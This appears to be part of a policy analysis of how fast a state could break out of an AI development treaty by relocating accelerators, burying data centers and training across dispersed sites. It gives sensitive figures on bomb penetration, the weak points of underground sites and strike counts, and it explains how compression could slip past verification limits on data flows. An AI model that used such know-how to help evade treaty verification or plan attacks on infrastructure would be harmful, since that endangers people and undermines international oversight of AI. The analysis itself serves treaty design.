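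Even a determined government probably could not remove most of this delay by waiving permits. Companies usually announce a data center only once they have a permit, and the study generally measures from the announcement or the start of construction, so the measured delay usually excludes the wait for a permit. On 11 January 2025, the operator at Abilene applied to Texas for permission to run ten gas turbines. It received permission on 22 January, but the first phase still took 13 months.

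A government can take stronger measures than waiving permits, such as cutting off other electricity customers, seizing transformers meant for someone else and putting army engineers to work. The 200 megawatts in the example is only about a fifth of a typical nuclear plant's output, so a large country willing to take electricity from other customers should be able to find enough. Delivering it to the right building is harder. The United Arab Emirates, where officials can direct state-owned utilities, averages 22 months in the study, only two months less than the United States. But that average rests largely on one enormous project, so it is weak evidence of how fast a state could connect 200 megawatts in an emergency.

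The shortage of equipment would affect the United States and China, the two most likely defectors, differently. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and can take up to five. The United States imports most of them, and many critical parts come from China, which would be very unlikely to keep supplying a country that had just broken an agreement with it. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. China would probably find the power faster than the United States, but it would have more trouble replacing any accelerators it lost.

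### The fastest builds so far

The most often quoted record for building a data center quickly is for Colossus. xAI says it built the site in 122 days after hearing that the work would take 24 months, a claim repeated in a slide from the investment firm BOND. Epoch AI dates the site's first 100,000 H100-equivalents to 2 September 2024, which fits xAI's account.

The builders saved time by starting with a former Electrolux factory and using mobile gas generators instead of waiting for the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the project unrepresentative, partly because xAI ran turbines there before it had formal air permits. A government breaking a treaty would be unlikely to let air permits delay it, so Colossus may be a better guide to breakout time than the average project.

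Company figures still need some caution. According to BOND, xAI said it doubled the site to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days. Epoch AI puts that milestone in February 2025, 168 days after the first milestone. xAI and Epoch AI may be counting different things, such as GPUs installed and GPUs in use. The Federation of American Scientists also found inconsistencies between company announcements and satellite images when it studied Colossus and a site in the Emirates.

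xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, is the closest match to the example in size. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that it had 200 megawatts running six months after the company bought a warehouse there. Epoch AI's rule of thumb falls between the two Memphis records. When its analysts see a finished roof in satellite images, they assume another 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, and longer if the power or cooling equipment is late. So three separate figures put the conversion of an existing building at four to six months.

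New buildings take longer, though the shell is seldom the cause of delay. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a New Jersey data center built with precast concrete and factory-made sections. In March 2025 its developer, DataOne, planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. The shell went up remarkably fast, but the power and cooling work went more slowly. Late deliveries delayed the project by two months, and in December half of the chillers were still being installed on the roof. The full 50 megawatts took 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still call very fast for the industry. The example needs four times as much capacity.

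Finke (2026) applies such records to treaty design in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Citing Epoch AI, he gives build times of about four months for the fastest frontier data center, presumably Colossus, and 12 months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site. He recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, so that the others have time to respond to a newcomer that has started building.

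All of these times may understate how long a build takes, because they start when construction becomes visible, and a company can order chillers and transformers long before then. A government's breakout time would also include the time needed to order and receive this equipment, unless the government had found an innocent reason to order it early.

### Mobile power

Generators on trailers could power a new site without a grid connection. Colossus at one point used about 460 megawatts of gas turbines, more than twice what the example needs. But demand from data centers has made turbines scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits of two to three years or more for large turbines, and one of the biggest manufacturers has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, take only three or four months but cost much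 more.

A government could requisition turbines already installed elsewhere, but it would also have to supply them with fuel. Oracle's planned data center in New Mexico shows how problems with fuel supply can delay power. The developer first applied for 34 turbines in one part of the site, in whatever mix of two models it could buy. It later switched to fuel cells, but all the gas was to come through a single new pipeline. State officials refused a route across public land, federal regulators opened a full review, and Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. A defecting government could overrule the officials, but it would still have to lay the pipe or choose a site that already has one.

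Diesel needs no pipeline, but a large site would need a lot of it. A liter yields about four kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a 200-megawatt site would burn about 1.2 million liters a day, or 40 tanker trucks' worth. Within four days, more trucks would have delivered fuel than had delivered accelerators, and a rival might notice the traffic. Diesel could cover a gap of a few weeks or power part of the site, but it is poorly suited to months of training.

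### Data centers in containers

Another shortcut is to build the data center in a factory. A containerized or modular data center consists of one or more weatherproof boxes that arrive with racks or space for them, power distribution, cooling equipment and fire protection already inside. Workers set it on a prepared surface and connect it. Most of the slow indoor work happens in the factory, so it can proceed while other crews prepare the site.

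ServerNews describes two models from the American company Armada, one of 1.77 megawatts and a newer one of 10 megawatts. Based on power alone, the example would fill about 102 of the small units or 18 of the large ones. In practice it would need a few more, because the racks don't divide evenly among units and some of the rated power may go to cooling.

ServerNews notes that these modules can be installed wherever electricity is available, but their need for power is also their main limit. Eighteen 10-megawatt modules need the same 180 megawatts as a building would, so using them shortens the work inside the data center but not the work of running a power line to it. The modules also need data links and cooling.

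Modules also take time to manufacture. Armada introduced its 10-megawatt unit only recently and raised $230 million in May to expand production, so it probably doesn't have 18 in stock. If a factory could finish two a month, the order would take nine months. The New Jersey project gives some reason to doubt promised delivery times, since its developer relied on factory-made parts and still took more than twice as long as planned. Modules would help most if a state had stocked them in advance.

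### Breakage and lost training time

Reliable breakage rates for moving racks of this kind are hard to find, so we have to assume a damage rate. The racks are dense and delicate, and together they contain about seven million internal copper cables. But each one has already survived a journey from the factory.

Suppose 5 percent of the racks, or 70, arrive with one broken compute tray each. Technicians could strip four of them for their 68 working trays and use those to repair the other 66. The lasting loss would be four racks, or 0.3 percent of the cluster. If all 70 were beyond repair, the loss would be 5 percent. If a truck carrying ten racks crashed and all ten were destroyed, the loss would be less than 1 percent. None of these losses would stop a large program, though a state cut off from new chips could not replace the lost racks.

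Training can also continue despite some failures. Meta reported in 2024 that it had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, or nearly eight a day. Operators know how to replace parts and restart training, and they would have to do so much more often in the first weeks after a move.

Lost time probably matters more than lost hardware. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a GB200 accelerator earns $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time. Idling 100,000 of them would therefore cost about $17 million a day, or about $700 million over six weeks. A government racing for superintelligence would care more about its position. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States took all its leading clusters offline for six weeks, it could lose about a fifth of that lead.

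Moving the accelerators in batches, as Soviet planners first intended at Kharkov, reduces how much compute is offline at once but gives the rival more time to strike. If the government moves a quarter of the accelerators at a time, the total loss of compute is the same as in a single move, since each accelerator is still offline for six weeks. Batches also suit new sites because their power tends to arrive in stages.

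### Three estimates

These estimates cover the time from the decision to defect until all 100,000 accelerators are working at the new site, assuming no finished hall is available at the start.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 months | 10 months | 30 months |
| Building | A large industrial building, ready to convert | A building that needs heavy work, or factory-made modules | New construction |
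| Electricity | A strong existing supply, with mobile generators for the rest | Generators and transformers taken from other users or ordered with priority | A new grid connection, with long waits for transformers |
| Cooling | Equipment already in the country and available at once | Ordered at the start, with some late deliveries | Suppliers abroad refuse to deliver |
| Basis | Colossus | Between Colossus 2 and the 13-month average for on-site power | The cautious estimate for grid projects |

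The low estimate requires nearly everything to go right at a scale somewhat larger than the original Colossus. The high estimate assumes the government behaves like an ordinary developer with bad luck, but a government that feared an attack would surely try something faster. The middle estimate is the most useful for planning, though it could easily be off by four months in either direction. Most of that uncertainty concerns transformers, generators and chillers. Doubling the haulage time would add only about a week.

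Relocation also completes a breakout only if the rival can't find or can't hit the new site. A converted factory is no stronger than the data center the accelerators came from, and its generators and chillers are in the open. A government that doubts it can keep the site secret or defend it from air attack would have to cover it with rock or concrete, which adds a different kind of construction project.

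## Putting AI compute underground

A government can protect its accelerators from air attack in three ways. It can cover a surface site with concrete and earth, which takes months and stops drones but not heavy bombs. It can move the accelerators into an existing mine, tunnel or bunker, which takes about a year. It can also excavate a new site, which takes about two years. Even a deep site depends on power lines and cooling equipment that a rival can still attack.

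### The drone strikes of 2026

In March 2026 a few Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks on Iran. *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) counts this among the first acknowledged military strikes on large cloud sites and reports that it disrupted banking, aviation, logistics and stock trading. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. That is longer than many training runs last, but the length of the outage is a poor measure of the physical damage because Amazon may have put off repairs while the war continued.

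The strikes led the Emirates to rethink a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the 26-square-kilometer campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering building some of them underground and putting those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. They also plan to add drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect costs or timing. Two of its sources expect the first gigawatt to go ahead with only modest added protection.

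In October 2026, Ukrainian drones attacked data centers belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and the Russian tax service. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Digital Development then approved recommendations for protecting such sites. The strictest recommendations cover data centers whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour, and say that those still under construction should go underground or into bunkers.

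These governments want protection from their current enemies, and a party to a vulnerability agreement could give the same reason for building underground. Treaty drafters could ban tunnels but still allow nets and blast walls, which hardly hinder a major air force.

### Cover at the surface

For data centers already in use, the Russian recommendations call for only layered defenses and making the sites harder to see from the air. The Insider reports that operators have begun hanging anti-drone nets and that the full set of measures could raise their prices by up to 10 percent. The ministry was probably right not to ask for more, because many data centers have chillers on the roof, and a heavy concrete slab overhead would need its own columns and foundations around a building full of running machines.

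Nets and earth walls take weeks to put up, and the accelerators can keep working in the meantime. A thick roof takes longer, and it may still fail against a major power. Iran's Shahed drones carry roughly 50 kilograms of explosive. By contrast, the standard American 2,000-pound penetrating bomb can go through almost two meters of reinforced concrete, and the 5,000-pound GBU-28 through about six. A rival could still reach a site under a few meters of concrete, but it would need heavier weapons or more of them.

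### Mines and bunkers that already exist

Norway has some of the largest underground data centers. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter opened in 2017 in a former olivine mine beside a fjord, which supplies its cooling water. Its owners advertise a capacity of about 200 megawatts, enough for 100,000 modern accelerators, but customers have used only part of it. Green Mountain, another Norwegian operator, runs a site of roughly 25 megawatts in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger.

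Other conversions are mostly smaller. ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026) lists a former military bunker in Korolyov, near Moscow, and a planned data center in a wartime air-raid shelter in Gothenburg. Such places suit customers who want secure storage or ordinary cloud services. Miller's *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (2026) calls them a specialized niche and an expensive solution.

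More than 10,000 underground military facilities are known worldwide, according to a US Army estimate cited by Traysar, an American-Israeli company that builds machines for underground warfare (Pulse 2.0, *Traysar Raises $25 Million To Build Subterranean Defense Technology*). Most of them are probably too small, too wet or too far from a strong power supply to hold 100,000 accelerators. A large mine next to a hydroelectric station would be much more useful, and a treaty could list such places in advance.

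Converting one means draining it, securing the roof, leveling the floors and making room for pipes and cables. Factory-built modules could save some of this work. Armada (2026) says its 10-megawatt Orion module can go inside an existing structure and reach customers within months of a deposit. Each module holds 40 racks with 2,880 accelerators, so 100,000 accelerators would need 35 modules. Just 20 modules would have enough power capacity for the site's 200 megawatts, so Armada has probably left room for chips that draw more electricity.

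The SS needed about four months to start missile assembly in the Mittelwerk tunnels, but it used forced labor and the assembly needed little power. A modern government would have to provide 200 megawatts of electricity and cooling, which would take about ten months at a surface site in the middle estimate. Working through a few tunnel entrances might add two months, for a total of about a year. Six months seems possible if the government has a dry mine, a strong grid connection and stocks of equipment.

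### Digging a new site

The most specific published estimate for new construction comes from Larry Hall, owner of Survival Condo, a Kansas company that sells bunkers. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), he estimates that an underground data center would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. His above-ground figure is fairly close to the two to three years that Boston Consulting Group, quoted by the University of Florida, gives for a typical data center on undeveloped land. Hall's commercial interest in bunkers gives him more reason to understate the underground building time than to exaggerate it.

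Hall puts the cost of building underground at more than $2,000 per square foot, twice that of a new building on the surface. He also priced an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot, which would make reuse cheaper than either. A Russian consultant quoted by ServerNews expects mining, waterproofing and ventilation to add only 30 to 40 percent to the cost of a comparable site above ground. The consultant's estimate may be lower because it includes equipment that Hall leaves out.

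Either way, the cost of the excavated shell would hardly stop a government. By Hall's figure, a shell of 130,000 square feet would cost about $260 million. The first gigawatt of the Emirati campus costs $30 billion, so 200 megawatts at the same rate would cost $6 billion. The shell would add about 4 percent to that.

Ordinary tunneling rates provide a check on Hall's figure of three years. If each of the 1,390 racks takes up three square meters, and pumps, switchgear and corridors need twice as much space as the racks, the site needs roughly 12,000 square meters. A tunnel one kilometer long, 12 meters wide and 8 meters high would provide that area and require removing about 100,000 cubic meters of rock. In sound rock, a crew using explosives typically advances about 25 meters a week at each working face, so digging the tunnel from four faces would take ten weeks.

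Before excavating the halls, crews have to survey the rock and dig access tunnels, which might take six months. Afterward they have to secure the roof, lay drains and floors, and install the power and cooling, which could take another nine months. The total is about 18 months if nothing goes badly wrong. Excavating the halls is one of the shorter steps, so faster digging would save relatively little time. A tunnel boring machine can dig faster than a crew using explosives, but manufacturers usually need about a year to build one.

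Construction times for completed underground projects vary widely. Norway dug an Olympic ice hockey arena into a mountain at Gjøvik between 1991 and 1993, removing about 140,000 cubic meters of rock. The US Air Force built its command center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado between 1961 and 1966. The most worrying case for a treaty is Tencent's data center in Guizhou, in southwestern China, which has more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels in a hillside. Construction began in 2017, and the first phase entered trial operation in May 2018, although it's unclear how much equipment was running by then. Tencent gives the planned capacity as 300,000 servers, which would draw 120 megawatts at 400 watts each.

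Two years is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for a government in a hurry. Hall's estimate of three years probably applies to a private customer who has to find land, financing and contractors.

Some companies hope to dig much faster. In September 2026 Traysar announced Terminus, a truck-mounted boring machine, and a partnership with Armada to put Armada's modules underground, though the two companies say only that they intend to explore combined systems. According to Simplify's *Traysar*, a company profile that reproduces the announcement, Traysar has not disclosed the machine's bore width, depth, speed or suitable ground conditions. Armada also says that a military customer had one of its modules running within six days, but it doesn't give the module's size or say that it was buried. A truck-mounted drill might be useful for cable shafts, but digging a chamber for 40 racks is a different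 job. Traysar also develops machines for breaking into tunnels and delivering payloads to otherwise inaccessible places, so its success could make existing bunkers less safe.

The estimates below measure the time from the decision until the accelerators are operating under protection. The high estimates for both underground options assume long waits for a grid connection.

| | Cover over an existing surface site | Existing mine or bunker | New excavation |
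|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 month | 6 months | 15 months |
| Middle | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| High | 12 months | 30 months | 48 months |
| Protects against | Drones, fragments and small warheads | Most conventional bombs, if the rock above is thick enough | Nearly all conventional bombs that have to go through the rock |

### How much protection depth buys

A penetrating bomb has a heavy, narrow steel case that carries the explosive into the ground before it detonates. Engineers often estimate how far it will get with an equation that C. W. Young of Sandia National Laboratories published in 1997:

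D = 0.000018 × S × N × (m/A)^0.7 × (v − 30.5)

Here D is the depth in meters, m the bomb's mass in kilograms, A its cross-section in square meters and v its impact speed in meters per second. N depends on the shape of the nose and is a little over 1. S depends on the ground and is about 1 for hard rock and 8 for loose soil.

The heaviest such bomb in service is the American GBU-57, which weighs about 13,600 kilograms and is 80 centimeters across. At an impact speed of 305 meters per second, the equation gives a penetration depth of about 7 meters in hard rock and nearly 60 meters in loose soil. Press reports usually say the bomb penetrates 60 meters, which is probably too much for granite. The explosion damages rock below the point where the bomb stops, and later bombs can follow the first into the same hole, so a safe roof has to be several times thicker than 7 meters. Fifty meters of good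 rock would probably protect against a handful of direct hits.

Nuclear weapons can destroy targets much deeper underground than conventional bombs can. The US National Academies concluded in 2005 that only nuclear weapons could threaten many of the most important buried targets. But a threat to use nuclear weapons against a data center would be much less credible than a threat of conventional bombing.

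The same depth would also protect the two likely parties unequally. The United States has the GBU-57 and stealth bombers to carry it, whereas China is not known to have an equivalent that could reach North America. A tunnel of modest depth in Colorado might therefore be safer from China than a deeper one in Guizhou from the United States. China would have reason to object to a treaty that allowed both sides the same thickness of roof.

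### The attack on Fordow

The closest thing to a test of underground protection came on 22 June 2025, when American bombers attacked Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Outside estimates put its halls 80 to 90 meters underground. Iran says it started building the plant in 2007. Enrichment began there at the end of 2011, so building the hardened plant took over four years even with a government's full backing.

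The bombers dropped twelve GBU-57s on Fordow. According to the Pentagon, they aimed six at each of two ventilation shafts instead of trying to break through the whole mountain. At each shaft, the first bomb removed the concrete cap Iran had placed there a few days earlier, and the next four went down the opening. American specialists had studied the site for some 15 years. They would have far less time to find the weak points of a newly built data center.

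Officials disagreed about how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program. In an early assessment that leaked to the press, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. A rival that bombed an underground data center could be just as unsure of the result, and it would have to decide quickly whether to attack again.

Accelerators would probably survive an attack better than Iran's centrifuges. Centrifuges spin very fast and are so sensitive to vibration that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought those at Fordow had stopped working. Accelerator racks have few moving parts, and engineers can mount them on springs. But a 200-megawatt data center needs much larger connections to the surface than Fordow, which probably drew no more than a few megawatts and so could have a few narrow shafts.

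### What remains within reach

The power supply is the easiest target, because a substation is large, exposed and slow to replace. Generators inside the mountain would remove the need for the substation, but they would require air, exhaust shafts and a constant supply of fuel. A hydroelectric station built into the same mountain would be better, since only the dam, the water intake and the outlet would be exposed. Few sites are suitable for one, and a rival would watch them closely.

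Cooling is harder to hide or protect because nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which must leave the mountain. Carrying away 200 megawatts with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes almost five cubic meters of water a second. Builders can use several outlets so that one bomb doesn't stop the flow, but each one is another opening. This is presumably why the Russian recommendations, as The Insider reports them, require protective structures to keep the cooling and power systems working in addition to the server halls.

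The tunnel entrances are also exposed. Bombing them would trap the staff and keep out spare parts, but the machines could run for a while if power and cooling continued. Cutting the data cables would do even less to stop a training run contained in one hall, though it would matter more if the government were using the site to run models for people elsewhere.

If a data center is in a deep tunnel, bombs mostly destroy its transformers, pumps and pipes, whereas in an exposed data center they destroy the accelerators, which may be impossible to replace. A government could take replacements for the damaged equipment from its other industries and might restart within weeks or months. Whether that counts as a completed breakout depends more on whether its rival is willing to keep bombing to prevent the restart than on how well the rock protects the site.

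### Are frontier sites too large and hot to bury?

Defenders of MAIM argue that frontier AI will remain open to sabotage partly because data centers are hard to put underground. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that they are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and effort away from the AI race.

It is possible to fit and cool a large AI data center underground. A one-gigawatt site would need about 500,000 cubic meters of excavation, by the same calculation as before. Each of the two underground machine halls at Baihetan, a hydroelectric dam in southwestern China, has more than twice that volume, at 438 meters long, 34 meters wide and almost 89 meters high. The Soviet Union ran three plutonium reactors inside a mountain near Krasnoyarsk and cooled them with water from the Yenisei river. At least one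 produced well over a gigawatt of heat. The first started up in 1958, eight years after the government ordered the project.

These examples support what Hendrycks and Khoja say about the time required. Nobody is known to have built a gigawatt AI data center underground, and the first gigawatt of the Emirati campus is above ground despite the real threat in the Gulf. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that burying facilities as large as those of Amazon and Google would be costly. He recommends keeping copies of the data in other regions, which is cheaper but does not protect the accelerators.

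But their argument is weaker if a defector needs to protect only part of its compute. Lefdal's advertised capacity suggests that an existing mine can hold 100,000 accelerators, and a government might have such a mine ready within a year. It could also bury ten 100-megawatt sites instead of a single one-gigawatt site, which would make it easier to find enough water and power for each. However, the sites would have to work together over long distances to train a new model.

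## Training one model across many separate sites

Fast private fiber should let a few dozen sites train a model together with a delay of only a few percent. Newer methods work over much slower links but may waste some compute. Spreading a program across sites makes it harder to destroy, though less so than one might expect from the number of sites.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, accelerators combine their proposed adjustments to the weights, called gradients, after every batch of text. Each weight has its own gradient, so the data in each exchange is about as large as the model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second.

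*Agora* (2026) describes a system for training over the internet. It lists fast links in a fixed layout, identical accelerators, and hardware that belongs to one operator and fails only occasionally as the conditions ordinary large-scale training depends on. Distance between sites can slow the links, and an attack could make hardware failures more frequent.

The simplest way for several sites to train a model with a trillion weights is data parallelism, in which each site has a full copy of the model and processes a share of every batch. At two bytes per gradient, each site sends and receives about 2 terabytes at every step. If the calculations take five seconds per step and the exchange may add no more than 5 percent, the data must cross in a quarter of a second, which requires 64 terabits per second. An office connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 27 minutes to transfer the data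 for each step.

Exchanging updates every 500 steps, or about every 42 minutes, reduces the traffic enormously:

| Exchange | Data sent per exchange | Speed needed if training pauses (5 percent delay) | Speed needed if training continues meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2 terabytes | 64 terabits per second | Only partly possible |
| Every 500 steps | 2 terabytes | 128 gigabits per second | 6.4 gigabits per second |
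| Every 500 steps, compressed to half a byte per weight | 0.5 terabytes | 32 gigabits per second | 1.6 gigabits per second |

Shorter steps would raise all of these speeds in proportion.

### Training with rare exchanges

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and one round works like this:

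1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and sends the difference.
4. The system averages the differences from all sites.
5. An "outer update" applies that average to the starting weights, and every site continues from the result.

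With M sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (starting weights − weights at site m).

If the outer update only subtracted Δ, the result would be the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' updates into the next one and produces a much better model. Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo with eight workers matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. It also coped with workers that left or joined partway through.

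Basic DiLoCo still sends all its data in one burst while the accelerators wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges each one at a different time, while the accelerators keep training. This spreads the traffic out evenly, so the links can be much slower.

Estimates of the lost efficiency differ. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo performs as models grow. Epoch AI calculates that training on eight nodes instead of one is like losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continues, training on 10,000 nodes would take six times the compute of a single cluster to reach the same result.

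A Google paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), reports almost no loss in performance. A five-billion-parameter model trained in eight separate groups averaged 69.8 percent on a set of text tests, against 70.1 percent with ordinary training. Larger models, up to nine billion parameters, also matched ordinary training. The two findings may be compatible, because average test scores can stay almost level even when training becomes noticeably less efficient.

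The Google paper is more relevant to what happens when a group of accelerators fails. In earlier versions of DiLoCo, all groups had to finish a round together, so one failed group could hold up the rest. In the new version, each group keeps training while a separate program, the syncer, merges updates from whichever groups respond. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a cluster divided into eight groups used 88 percent of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could drop failed chips and continue. If a site were bombed, the surviving groups could carry on in the same way, although the bombed site would not come back as a failed chip does.

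Every DiLoCo site holds the whole model, so the weights survive as long as one site does. Other methods give each site only some of the model's layers, which lets smaller machines take part. Losing a site could then destroy part of the model unless another site had a copy.

### The largest public runs

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. A government would have more in common with the companies, but the companies publish far less about their runs than the communities do.

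Covenant-72B is the largest community run described in detail. Its participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, most of them probably with a single server of eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. They trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the accelerators were computing about 94.5 percent of the time.

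Each participant compressed its updates by sending only 64 of every 4,096 values and reducing each of those to two bits. Even with this compression, the stated link speeds of 110 megabits per second up and 500 down look too low. By my arithmetic, each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes and would take over two minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second. The reported times fit much better if the speeds are in mega*bytes* per second, which would make the links eight times faster but still ordinary for a commercial building.

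Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent but did better than Covenant-72B on several other tests. Consilience, an earlier 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about the same as guessing. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 14 servers, scored 32.7 percent.

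Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. One organization controlled all the sites, which is closer to what a government would do, but the model was small.

All of these runs used far less compute than frontier training runs. Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10²³ calculations, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025. In late 2025, the network behind Covenant-72B performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful calculations per second. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly 18 years.

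That gap mostly reflects how few accelerators the volunteers had. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale but doubts that volunteers will gather enough compute this decade. A defecting government would already have the accelerators, so it would mainly be unsure whether the methods still work with a model more than ten times larger and sites a thousand times larger.

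### Private fiber between campuses

With good enough links, a government could avoid that uncertainty and train in the ordinary way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would exchange gradients after every five-second step. Bandwidth is a bigger problem than distance. Light travels the length of the fiber in 24 milliseconds, but moving the data within a quarter of a second takes 6,000 terabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

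Epoch AI estimates that such a network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The design is still theoretical, and it may assume too large a training run. Epoch AI's earlier *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that no three-month run could efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ calculations with existing technology, less than half of what this design assumes.

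A trillion-parameter model would need far less. Neighboring sites would have to exchange about 70 terabits per second, after allowing for signal travel time. At the rates Epoch AI assumes, two fiber pairs could carry this, and a standard long-distance cable contains 144 pairs. A government could probably commandeer spare fibers, and would then mainly have to install equipment at the ends and amplifiers along the route.

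Companies have already begun to train single models across separate sites. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, although the buildings that trained Gemini 2.5 were probably close together. In 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft is building a network to link large AI data centers in different regions. Companies are linking sites mostly to get more electricity, and Epoch AI expects them to prefer a single large campus wherever they can get enough power. But a government could also use the links for dispersal once they exist.

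### Work that needs less traffic

Training a model from scratch is the hardest kind of AI work to spread across many sites. Running finished models is the easiest, because the copies need little communication with each other. If an attack destroys a fifth of the sites, a fifth of the copies are lost and the rest keep working. Models that generate training data can also work separately.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, falls in between. Many machines generate attempts, called rollouts, and a trainer uses the scores of these attempts to adjust the model's weights. The machines generating rollouts can use weights that are a few updates old, so a slow connection does not stop them. In INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI calls the largest dispersed run of this kind, more than 800 nodes helped train a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating rollouts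 used four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

If a large program kept the same ratio, it could spread 80 percent of its accelerators across sites connected by slow links. The remaining 20 percent, which do the training, would still be an attractive target unless the government dispersed them too.

A treaty could make use of this difference in traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting the data that flow in and out of small groups of accelerators, such as 128 chips, so that they can exchange text but not gradients. Compression like Covenant-72B's makes such a limit harder to enforce. With that compression, training a trillion-parameter model that shares updates every 500 steps would need an upload speed of only about 90 megabits per second, although nobody has tested that combination at scale. If each accelerator produces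 1,000 tokens of text per second at two bytes per token, a site with 10,000 accelerators would send 160 megabits per second, while a group of 128 would send only about 2. A limit that allows this much text could therefore still prevent such training if it applied to small groups, but not if it applied only to whole sites.

### How much safety dispersal buys

The last row of the table gives the power that a single cluster would need to do the same work as a one-gigawatt program (about 500,000 modern accelerators) spread evenly over 5, 50 or 500 sites. The figures come from applying Epoch AI's pessimistic trend to DiLoCo training, assuming that each site trains its own copy of the model.

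| | 5 sites | 50 sites | 500 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per site | 200 megawatts | 20 megawatts | 2 megawatts |
| Accelerators per site | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Sites destroyed to remove a fifth of capacity | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Power left after losing a fifth | 800 megawatts | 800 megawatts | 800 megawatts |
| Sites destroyed to remove four fifths | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Useful training capacity after losing a fifth | 610 megawatts | 390 megawatts | 250 megawatts |

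Losing a fifth of the sites at the start would stretch a 100-day run to about 125 days, a delay that would hardly be decisive. To stretch it to 500 days, the rival would have to destroy four fifths of the sites. If there were five sites, a major air force could carry out the four successful attacks needed in one night. Destroying 40 of 50 sites would take a large operation, and destroying 400 of 500 would take a military campaign.

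The number of missiles needed rises more slowly than the number of sites, because smaller buildings take fewer missiles to destroy. If a 200-megawatt campus takes 20 missiles and a two-megawatt building takes one or two, destroying 500 of the buildings takes only five to ten times as many missiles as destroying five of the campuses. For comparison, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a single Syrian air base in 2017. A government could also surround five sites with air defenses but could hardly protect 500 that way.

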